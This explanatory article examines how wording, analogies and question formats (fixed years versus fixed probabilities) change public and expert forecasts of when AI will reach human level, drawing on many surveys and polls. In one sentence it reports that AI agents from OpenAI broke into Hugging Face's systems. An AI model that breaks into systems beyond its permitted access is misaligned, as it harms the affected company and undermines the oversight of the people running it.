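# How analogies and framings shift public estimates of AI timelines

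## What is a framing effect, and what are people asked about AI timelines?

A framing effect occurs when the way an issue is presented changes people's answers. An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level, such as doing most human work. People give it as a year, or as the probability that AI will reach that level by a certain year. Researchers have collected these forecasts from the public for about a decade, and some have run experiments to test whether different wording, a comparison or a warning changes the answers. Most of these experiments measure how worried people are about AI, and few measure the date they expect.

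In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, a survey of the Swedish public, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) argue that the dates people expect can influence investment, the adoption of technology and people's choice of education. They also argue that regulation becomes harder if experts and the public expect dangerous systems at very different times. So it matters whether a published figure reflects what people believe or only the wording of the question.

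### One question, taken apart

In 2018 a sample of 2,000 American adults forecast the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence". Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported the results in *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their study of American attitudes to AI, and printed the survey's exact wording in *Appendix B*. Respondents read that such intelligence exists when machines can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The one example was asking the subtle common-sense questions that travel agents ask. Respondents had to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as jury service. They then gave the percentage chance that the technology would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54%, 70% and 88%.

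Zhang and Dafoe used a different definition in a pilot survey in July 2017. They asked users of Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, about "human-level AI", meaning systems with the intelligence of an average human being. The median estimate of the chance that such systems would exist within ten years was 44%. It is unclear how much of the ten-point gap between the pilot and the main survey comes from the definition, since the two surveys also drew on different people in different years. The organisation AI Impacts, in its surveys of AI researchers, also uses the main survey's term, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but defines it more strictly as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A related term in those surveys, "full automation of labour" (FAOL), covers whole occupations.

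The example in the definition could also be different. A travel agent's questions may sound easy to someone who books flights online. The same definition might have felt more remote if the example had been a surgeon's or a novelist's work.

Surveys also differ in their answer format. The American survey used a fixed-years question, in which the researcher names future years and respondents say how probable the event is by each. In a fixed-probabilities question, the researcher names the probabilities and respondents give the year by which each will be reached. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a third format. Their respondents first chose between "will" and "will not", and only those who chose "will" then picked one of six periods, from less than a year to more than 20 years. About 72% answered that AI would never do all types of jobs as well as humans. In the American survey, which did not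 offer "never" as an answer, only 2% put the chance within 50 years below 5%. The two surveys also differ in country, year and definition, so the format cannot explain the whole gap, though the Swedish team suspected that their own wording had made people more sceptical.

Answers may also depend on whether each person is asked about several time spans at once. Anyone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years side by side will notice that the numbers ought to rise. In another part of the American survey, each person saw only one version of a statement that automation and AI will create more jobs than they eliminate. Agreement was 21% for the 10-year version and 22% for the 20-year and 50-year versions. People may have ignored the date, or they may believe that the balance of jobs will not change over time. Still, this design is a better test of whether respondents notice the date than asking each person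 about all three time spans.

Finally, some surveys include text that introduces AI. Well before the forecast question, the Americans read a short definition of AI and five applications drawn at random from a list of fourteen, which included spam filters and the diagnosis of skin cancer. Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, opened a questionnaire by describing AI as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". Surveys include such text because people understand the term "AI" differently. When Zhang and Dafoe asked 493 respondents which technologies use AI, 64% ticked social robots and 29% ticked Google Translate.

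"Transformative AI" is an even looser term. It usually means AI that would change the economy or society on a very large scale, but the threshold varies between surveys. Fors Connolly and colleagues, for example, apply the word "transformative" to outcomes as different as medical breakthroughs and superintelligent machines beyond human control.

### The date and the worry

A person's estimate of when an event will happen doesn't indicate whether they welcome or dread it. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans, who thought high-level machine intelligence was slightly more likely than not by 2028 but disagreed about whether it would be good or harmful. In the survey, 34% expected it to be harmful on balance, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. A little over a quarter expected it to be good. Among all respondents, 31% supported developing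 it and 27% opposed it.

A message can therefore change how worried people are about AI without changing when they expect it to match humans, or the reverse. Reading about a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice may make someone more worried but gives them no reason to expect human-level AI sooner. If they hear that a system has solved a famous mathematical problem, they may expect it ten years earlier and be delighted. Worry and timeline estimates may well be linked, but a researcher has to measure both to find out. Construal level theory, the idea that people picture distant events more abstractly than near ones, suggests one possible link.

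Some survey items mix expectations about AI timelines with expectations of harm. In one question in *Appendix B*, respondents estimate the likelihood of "harmful consequences of artificial intelligence" within the next 10 years. A high answer could mean that the person expects powerful AI soon or expects harm from the AI that already exists. Zhang and Dafoe did measure likelihood and severity separately. Of the 573 people who received this item, 28% put the chance above 60%, and 35% expected a severe or catastrophic impact if such consequences occurred.

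### Four things that go by the name of framing

In the strictest sense, framing changes how something is described without changing its content. The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They told 152 students that a disease would probably kill 600 people and offered two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. A second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. The options were the same as before, because saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, but only 22% chose the certain one.

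Their explanation, prospect theory, assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. A prospect that yields *x* with probability *p* and *y* with probability *q* has the value *w*(*p*)*v*(*x*) + *w*(*q*)*v*(*y*), where *v* is the felt value of an outcome and *w* is the weight a person gives to a probability. Each additional life saved or lost changes *v* by less than the one before. When outcomes are described as lives saved, the reference point is that everybody dies, so saving 200 people for certain feels better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. When they are described as deaths, the reference point is that nobody dies, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths.

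This is equivalence framing: the same content in two logically equivalent forms. For AI timelines, a researcher could ask half the sample for the chance that human-level AI exists by 2050 and the other half for the chance that it still does not. The two averages should add up to 100%. If they don't, the answers are inconsistent, whatever the future brings. (One reservation: a reader may take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200", and then the two versions are no longer quite the same.)

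Emphasis framing stresses different aspects of an issue, so the content itself differs. Zhang and Dafoe gave all their respondents a short news item about an AI arms race between the United States and China. Some then read an argument for keeping ahead of China, and others read a warning about accidents and war. A respondent who becomes more cautious after reading the warning is not being inconsistent. An analogy compares AI with something familiar so that people can apply what they know about that thing to AI. The analogy may be a bad one, or people may rely on it too heavily, but a new comparison can be a good reason to reconsider. New information is the clearest example of such a reason. People who hear that most experts expect human-level AI in 2047, and then move their own estimates towards that date, are learning from what they heard.

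Equivalence framing is the only type in which a shift in answers shows inconsistency by itself. The other types are hard to separate in practice. For example, the arms-race texts quoted Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and these quotations both stressed a theme and gave some readers new information.

### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign each respondent one version of a text or question. With enough respondents, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics, knowledge of AI and everything else, including things nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the version they saw caused the difference.

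The arms-race study shows how an effect is calculated, although it measured support for a policy rather than estimates of a date. The control group of 510 people read only the opening news item, while another 505 people also read the nationalist argument. In the control group, 49.4% agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, compared with 47.8% in the nationalist group. The effect is the difference, −1.6 percentage points. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations (the typical spread of answers around the average) to compare results across different scales. Here the effect is about −0.08 standard deviations on the five-point agreement scale, excluding people who did not know. Both figures are relative to the control text, which itself contained the words "AI arms race".

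A second sample would have given a slightly different number. The standard error measures this wobble, and for two percentages it is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂],

which comes to 3.1 points here if one ignores the survey weights. The 95% confidence interval reaches about two standard errors to each side: from a fall of roughly 8 points to a rise of roughly 5. Over many repetitions of the survey, 95% of the intervals built in this way would contain the true effect. Zhang and Dafoe report their own margins of error at the same 95% level.

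Before running a study, researchers can calculate the smallest effect it would probably detect. By the usual convention (an 80% chance of a statistically significant result), this is about 2.8 standard errors, or almost 9 points with groups of this size. A true effect of 4 points would usually go undetected, so a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference, does not prove that a text has no effect. Showing that any effect is too small to matter requires a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude every effect that would matter, and halving the interval's width takes four times as many respondents. Effects on forecast dates are even harder to detect because answers range from 2030 to 2200 or "never". A shift of several years can go unnoticed among such varied answers, and an average that includes "never" cannot be calculated.

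The opposite mistake, a false alarm, becomes more likely with each extra comparison. If no effect exists, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Zhang and Dafoe tested whether the terms "AI", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics" changed which of ten technologies people ticked. They divided the threshold by ten, which is known as a Bonferroni correction (*Appendix C* of their study).

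Some studies instead use a before-and-after design, in which the same people answer, read a message and answer again. Each person serves as their own baseline, so differences between people do not distort the comparison. But without a control group, researchers cannot isolate the effect of the message. People may change their answers because they have had time to think, because they guess what the researcher hopes to find, or, if weeks pass between rounds, because of the news. A control group that answers twice and reads something unrelated in between would address most of these problems.

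### Why wording might move a forecast

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, three of which come up often in work on AI. The first is anchoring, in which a number or example pulls people's answers towards it, even when it is plainly irrelevant. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations countries that were African was above or below the number on the wheel. People then estimated the percentage itself. Those who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who saw 65 gave 45%. Payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

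A second experiment in the same paper is closer to the question of timelines. Tversky and Kahneman compared asking for the value that matches a given probability with asking for the probability that matches a given value. The two procedures are formally equivalent, like the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years formats. For 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group named values that they thought had a 10% or a 90% chance of being too high. A second group received the first group's median values and estimated the odds. Consistent answers would have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1. This fits the idea that people who must supply a probability start from even odds, or from the value in the question, and adjust too little. The American median of 54% for 2028 may reflect the same tendency, or it may reflect respondents who had no idea and answered about 50%.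 That survey has no comparison group to distinguish the two explanations.

The second mechanism is ease of imagining. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, yet 105 people favoured first place for most of the letters, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. They suggested that, for events without precedent, people build a story that leads from the present to the event and judge the event more likely if the story is easy to build. Their example was a film about an accident that starts a nuclear war, which makes such a war seem more probable. This part of the paper is speculation, as the experiments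 tested simpler judgments, such as those about words and permutations. If it is right, worry could influence the dates people give for AI, because people dwell on outcomes they strongly desire or fear, and what they dwell on may come to seem more likely.

The third mechanism is carrying over features from a familiar case. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) described analogy as mapping knowledge from a base domain that people understand to a target domain they want to understand. People mainly carry over relations between things, not the attributes of the things themselves. When they compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the idea that small bodies circle a central one, not the sun's heat or colour. Similarly, people who compare AI with electricity could carry over the delay between invention and use, and so estimate a late date, because decades passed before factories had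 reorganised around electric motors.

*Analogy*, an encyclopedia entry by Gentner (2025), reports that early research found people often fail to recall a useful parallel that they demonstrably know, and tend to recall cases with similar surface features. Later work disputed these findings. If they hold for AI, a person who hears the word without a comparison may think of a talking robot before electric motors, and a writer who supplies a comparison could change that person's answer without adding any facts about AI.

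## What do ordinary surveys show, and why can they not settle how much wording matters?

In an ordinary opinion survey, everyone answers the same question, so the results can't show how different wording would have changed the answers. Most of the surveys on AI that pollsters published in 2026 are of this kind, and nearly all of them measure concern. Far fewer surveys ask the public when powerful AI will arrive. Three of these disagree even on whether the public expects it earlier or later than experts do.

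### When people expect powerful AI

In the American survey of 2018, the median respondent gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028. Zhang and Dafoe show in *High-level machine intelligence* that answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 30% to 70%. Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave somewhat lower probabilities, mainly for the most distant date. Their median was 50% for 2028 and 70% for 2038, when it matched the median among people without such a degree. For 2068 it was 73%, compared with 88% among people without one. Only 195 of the 2,000 respondents had such a degree, so their medians are less certain.

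Zhang and Dafoe also turned the public's answers into a single date to compare with a forecast by AI researchers. They fitted a smooth curve of rising probability to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. That year was 2026 for the public and, by the same procedure, 2061 for the researchers, whom Grace and colleagues had surveyed in 2016.

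The researchers had used a stricter definition, which required machines to beat all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this could explain a 35-year gap. They also pointed to their 2017 pilot survey, which they say used the researchers' definition and in which the public again gave early dates (a median chance of 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067). But the pilot asked only about average human intelligence, a far lower bar than outperforming everyone, so we still don't know how the public would have answered under the stricter definition.

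The Swedish survey produced very different results. Between June and October 2024, Fors Connolly and colleagues invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to answer a web questionnaire covering six outcomes. They later sent a paper version to those who had not replied. They received 1,026 responses, a response rate of 25%. People who find AI interesting may have been more willing to reply.

| Outcome of AI development | Will happen | Within 10 years | After more than 20 years |
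|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical advances | 82.6% | 57.3% | 4.1% |
| Very large increase in unemployment | 40.9% | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| Very large improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 20.2% | 3.7% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% | 13.1% | 5.4% |

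All percentages refer to everyone who answered, including those who chose "will not". According to the paper's abstract, people expect human-level AI to be more than 20 years away, but the figures don't support this. Only 5.4% chose that period for machines that do all jobs, more than twice as many expected such machines within ten years, and the typical Swedish answer was "never".

More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that do all jobs as well as humans. This is odd, because a machine too clever for anyone to control should presumably be able to do a human's job. Perhaps "all types of jobs" made people think of nurses, priests and footballers, while "superintelligent machines" made them think of science fiction films. Or perhaps they believed in clever software but doubted that robots would ever have the dexterity for manual work. The same people answered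 both questions in the same sitting, so differences between samples can't explain the gap. But the two questions describe different things, so the gap is not purely an effect of wording.

The Swedish data also show that attitudes and dates can vary independently. From the answers on five of the outcomes (all except the one about jobs), Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted people into a mostly optimistic group (47%), an ambivalent group (42%) and a sceptical group (11%). Education was the strongest predictor of which group a person belonged to, but it had no significant correlation with any of the dates. This comparison is limited because only people who expected an outcome gave a date for it, and they are a smaller and more like-minded set.

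The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts. The institute regularly puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the American public. In April and May 2026 it asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The tasks come from a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

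All three groups also forecast the longest tasks that a model would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. Their forecasts hardly differed, at 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year. Together, the public's two medians imply that the record would double within eight months and then take more than ten years to go from three hours to eight. A few people may have good reasons for that view, but it seems more likely that many answered each question separately without working out the rate of progress their answers implied.

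The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the relevant tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

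In 2018 the American public expected very capable AI decades earlier than experts did, but in 2026 it expected a software milestone seven years later than they did. This reversal does not establish that the public has become more cautious or experts less so, because the surveys asked different questions of different people. The earlier question covered almost all economically relevant tasks, while the later one covered software tasks of a certain length. Many members of the public in the institute's panel had also taken part in earlier research, and they are probably more engaged than the average American. Any of these differences could have reversed the order.

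Another of the institute's questions has analogies built into its answers. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Forecasters assign probabilities to the levels that AI might reach by 2040. The public's mean expected level was 7.18 in the summer of 2025 and 7.25 nine months later, while the superforecasters moved from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts from 7.86 to 8.06. Because the question stayed the same, the answers can fairly be compared over time. But the institute did not test whether people would have rated AI differently without the examples of credit cards and electricity.

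### What people fear, and how pollsters ask about it

Ordinary opinion polls seldom ask for a date. A Fox News poll of registered voters, conducted from 28 February to 2 March 2026, came fairly close by asking how much AI would change the way we live "in the next few years". 53% chose "a lot", up from 43% in 2023. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, while 38% found the pace about as expected and 8% slower. But we can't infer from these answers when people expect human-level AI, because someone surprised by the pace might now expect it in 2035 or in 2135.

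Questions about catastrophe are more common, but they ask about different things. Fox News asked how concerned voters were that AI would eventually take control of humans. The British firm Public First, polling for *Politico*, asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity and offered a choice of several levels of risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, quotes the question Quinnipiac asked in September: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The answers appear in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Also in September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*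 (2026).

Other polls concern the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that included a "not sure" option. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. In the newest poll on loss of control, the polling group Russian Field and the website Naked Science asked Russians in November whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) gives the figures.

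| Source | Date in 2026 | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | US adults | Pace of AI | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Fox News | 28 February–2 March | 1,004 US registered voters, by telephone or online | AI eventually taking control of humans | 52% extremely or very concerned, 47% not very or not at all |
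| The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, online | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | US adults | Threat to human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
| Bull | Published 8 October | US adults | Pace of AI | 64% too fast |
| Komsomolskaya Pravda | 3–6 November | 1,800 Russian adults, online | Fears of AI escaping human control | 18% definitely justified, 41% rather justified, 31% exaggerated, 10% unsure |

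It is hard to conclude that concern among Americans rose from 52% in March to 73% in September, because the two polls used different answer scales. The March poll, by Fox News, offered "extremely", "very", "not very" and "not at all" concerned, with nothing in the middle. The September poll, by Quinnipiac, offered "somewhat concerned", and almost half of its 73% chose that. If we count only people who were at least "very concerned", Quinnipiac's figure drops to 38%, which is 14 points below Fox News's rather than 21 points above it.

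Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten human survival. This seems right, since it would be strange to be concerned about something one thinks impossible, but it doesn't show how likely they think the threat is. "Could potentially" covers even very small risks, and a person who puts the risk at one in a thousand can sensibly be "somewhat concerned". The *Politico* poll is more informative because it separates the 17% who think destruction "almost certain" from the 26% who see a "moderate" risk. Even so, "moderate" has no number attached, and one person may use it to mean 5% and another 40%. Neither question covers when people think this might happen.

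Worry about the pace of AI is also different from an estimate of when AI will reach human level. Someone may think AI is advancing too quickly because students use it to write essays or because people are losing jobs to it, yet expect that it will never match a human mind.

The answer options matter in milder questions too. In a Pew survey of June 2026 that Roser includes in his comparison, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the answer in between. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by more than five to one. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, 55% chose harm and 34% good, a ratio of only about 1.6 to 1. In late March and early April, YouGov (2026) let people tick as many feelings as they liked, and 54% ticked "cautious" and 47% "concerned". Someone who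 ticked "concerned" may well be more excited than concerned, and someone who left it blank may have felt that "cautious" covered it.

The two polls' questions about daily life allow an even closer comparison. In April, about a month after Quinnipiac's poll, Fox News asked voters whether AI helps or hurts various parts of life. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that "hurts" led "helps" by 5 points on people's daily lives, whereas the negative answer had led by 21 points in Quinnipiac's poll. The polls used different verbs and offered different answers. On most of the items that Balara lists, between a fifth and a third of voters chose neither "helps" nor "hurts", while only 11% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose neither harm nor good. But the Fox News voters were also rating AI's effects on privacy (63% "hurts") and jobs (56%), and daily life may have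 seemed fairly safe by comparison.

Answers about policy can shift in a similar way. In the *Politico* poll, 48% preferred to pause development because AI is already "good enough", and 31% preferred to continue. Later that month, a Quinnipiac University poll gave people four options. Only 30% wanted to stop the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted to slow down. Plausibly, many people who would choose a pause over full speed want something in between, which would also fit the CBS News finding that Americans want to slow development rather than stop it. But the two polls used different samples and described a pause differently, so the comparison cannot confirm this.

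In April 2026, researchers at Chapman University asked 1,221 American adults to rate many fears on the same scale, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. The survey found that 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, almost the same share as feared that someone they love would fall seriously ill (51.8%). More people feared corrupt officials (61.1%). Few would claim that Americans dread AI's effect on politics as much as a loved one's serious illness, so these percentages probably measure agreement that something is bad more than they measure dread.

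### Why the gaps between polls have no single cause

When two polls disagree, the gap between their results is a sum of several parts:

gap = wording + answer options + sample + mode + date + chance

"Mode" means the way people answer, such as by telephone or online. The gap between two polls is one known number made up of six unknown ones, which can cancel out or reinforce one another. A published margin of error covers only chance, so it would be the same however well or badly the question was worded. Fox News warns in its description of method that wording and order can influence results, in addition to sampling error.

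Polls can get very different answers to the same question because they sample different people. Roser describes a poll of volunteers from an online panel in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, it found 3%. Because of cases like this, Roser included only surveys with random samples. Even these surveys differ, because some cover all adults and others only registered voters, who tend to be older and to follow the news more closely.

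The effect of survey mode is harder to see. Of the 1,004 voters in the Fox News poll of February and March, 746 spoke to a live interviewer and 258 filled in a form online. Online forms list "not sure" as an option, but people on the telephone usually have to volunteer it, and some may prefer to give an opinion they don't really have. Others may not want to tell a stranger that they are afraid of robots.

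The surveys also differ in what was in the news when people answered. Between the Fox News poll and Quinnipiac's September poll, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face, and several heads of AI companies called for slower development. The Swedish fieldwork was still under way in October 2024, when researchers behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, received a Nobel Prize. Fors Connolly and colleagues mention the prize when they discuss why so many Swedes expected medical advances.

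Differences between the two American parties show how hard it is to separate these causes. In the Fox News poll of February and March, Republicans were among the groups most worried about AI taking control of humans, with 58% extremely or very concerned, against 52% of all voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". In the *Politico* poll of the same month, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. These results fit two explanations. "Taking control" may appeal to a conservative fear of being governed by outsiders, and "risks" in general to a liberal distrust of large companies. Or the wording may hardly matter, and Republicans may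 have become calmer once President Trump dismissed the warnings.

Polls that agree are no easier to interpret. In February, 63% of Pew's respondents chose "too quickly", and in October, 64% of AP-NORC's chose "too fast". The wording and the eight months between the polls may have made no difference, or worry may have grown while some difference between the questions hid the growth. YouGov (2026) reports that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in a poll of 9–11 May. When YouGov asked a similar question about three weeks later, the share was 71% among Democrats, 66% among Republicans and 59% among Independents, so the national figure must have been lower. Since the pollster was the same and the polls were close together, small differences between the questions, chance, or both could explain the change.

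One partial remedy is to repeat a question word for word, which leaves time as the main difference. Quinnipiac has repeated its question on whether AI will do more harm or good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 11 points higher in March 2026 than in April 2025, as The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports. Despite the summer's events, it was 53% in September, which the pollsters describe as little changed. But YouGov's September article has "concerns are rising quickly" in its title. News about runaway agents may change what people think about the risks of AI in general without changing what they expect in their own daily lives, so a correction for date that works for one question may fail for another.

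Changes in wording also make long-running surveys hard to interpret. When Pew first asked about concern and excitement in 2021, negative answers outnumbered positive ones by about two to one, compared with more than five to one in 2026. But the 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a definition that mentioned recognising speech or pictures. Roser notes that Pew treats the two versions as one trend. Speech recognition is a rather harmless example, so mentioning it may have kept concern down a little in 2021. It is unlikely to explain most of the change, given how much AI itself has changed since then. We can't tell how much it contributed, because no group in 2026 answered the old version.

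In all five of the surveys Roser collected, more Americans were negative than positive about AI, so the differences in questions and answer options didn't reverse the balance in these surveys. There is no comparable set of surveys for forecasts of when AI will arrive, and the few results that exist disagree on whether the public or experts expect it sooner.

### Comparisons inside a single survey

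Comparisons between questions in the same survey are more reliable, because the sample, mode and date stay the same. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans, who rated their concern about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. Of the participants, 55% chose one of the two highest levels of concern for society, but only 35% did so for their own lives. Each person's two ratings show that 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, 2.4% were more concerned for themselves, and the rest gave equal ratings.

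This matters for reading the polls because some pollsters ask about "society", others about "day-to-day lives", and others about both at once. The difference between the two ratings averaged about half a point on a scale from 0 to 5. People may have exaggerated it slightly, since someone answering two similar questions in a row may suppose that the researcher wants different answers. The participants came from a recruitment platform, so the exact shares may not hold for the whole country. But so few people leaned the other way that the direction is hardly in doubt.

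People may also give milder answers when asked about "worry" than about "concern". Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 in the second wave of its Pulse survey. Asked how much they worried about AI's impact on their lives and on society, 37% answered "only a little bit" and 19% "not at all". Worry had grown since 2023. A randomly chosen person in 2025 had a 59% chance of being more worried than one from April 2023, where 50% would mean no difference. Compared with the summer of 2024, that chance was only 51%. People can be concerned about a danger without spending much time worrying about it, so wording may partly explain the contrast with the alarming polls of 2026, but the difference in year may equally explain it.

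Rethink Priorities also compared two wordings directly. Half of the people who rated a set of statements about AI saw one that expressed concern about problems such as biased algorithms and violations of privacy. The other half saw a version that ranked such problems above more speculative dangers. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.4 with the first version and 1.0 with the second. Apart from chance, only the wording can explain this difference. But the second version makes an additional claim. A person who fears both biased algorithms and human extinction has good reason to agree with it less, so the lower score is not a sign of confusion.

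The Clearer Thinking study also included an experiment in which participants rated their concern about 16 possible problems, from deepfakes to superintelligence. The study randomly assigned 200 people to read only a one-sentence definition of each problem and 203 to also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence was quite frightening, and included a billion cooperating AIs and the possible end of all life on Earth. On a scale from 0 to 4, average concern across the 16 problems was 0.14 points higher among people who read the longer descriptions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

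Travis M. concludes that extra detail is unlikely to distort surveys of concern very much, which is reasonable for large distortions. If people's averages typically differ by about one point, which is a guess, the standard error is about 0.1, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.06 to a rise of 0.34. A rise of a third of a point would be worth knowing about, since it would be more than half as large as the gap between concern for society and concern for oneself. Most participants also said they already knew at least a moderate amount about AI, and the short definitions were already fairly alarming, so the longer texts may have had little left to add. The study did not test whether wording changes the dates people expect, because participants rated only how concerned they were.

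## Does it matter whether people are asked for a year or for a probability?

Suppose a survey asks a woman how many years it will take until human-level AI is 50% likely to exist, and she answers 20. Another survey asks her for probabilities, and she answers 30% within 20 years and 55% within 40. If her probability rises in a straight line between those two answers, it gains 1.25 points a year and reaches 50% after 36 years. Her answers to the two surveys imply dates 16 years apart, even though she learned nothing new about AI between them.

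Her case is imaginary, but AI researchers as a group answered in much the same way in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A question she answers with a year is called a fixed-probabilities question, and one she answers with probabilities is called a fixed-years question. The names are easy to mix up because they describe what the researcher supplies, not what the respondent answers.

A person's view of when an AI milestone will arrive can be drawn as a curve showing the probability that it arrives by each year. Fixed-years questions ask for the probability at certain years, and fixed-probabilities questions ask for the year at which the probability reaches certain levels. Anyone with a settled curve in mind would give answers that lie on it in either format, so a consistent gap between the formats is an equivalence framing effect. This effect is on the estimated date itself, which few other experiments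 measure.

### AI researchers give later dates when the years are fixed

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals took part. The researchers randomly assigned each person one question format and kept it the same throughout to avoid confusion. In *FAQ* (2025), a reply to critics of the surveys' methods, Grace writes that her team tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. This makes it less likely that many respondents misread the questions.

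Respondents had to consider when HLMI (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) would be feasible, not when companies would adopt it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. According to AI Impacts, half gave the number of years until HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely, while the other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years.

In the fixed-probabilities group, the 50% point came after 17 years, in 2040. In the fixed-years group, it came after 34 years, in 2057. Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

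These dates come from fitted curves, but the gap also appears in the raw answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the medians from 2023 for HLMI and for FAOL, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until 10%, 50% and 90% | Fixed years: probability by each date |
|---|---|---|
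| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Researchers asked for a year gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. Those asked for a probability gave a median of 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. Asking for a probability also produced later estimates for FAOL. Researchers asked for a year put a 10% chance at 40 years and a 50% chance at 70 years, which gives about 23% at 50 years by linear interpolation. Those asked for a probability gave 10% at 50 years.

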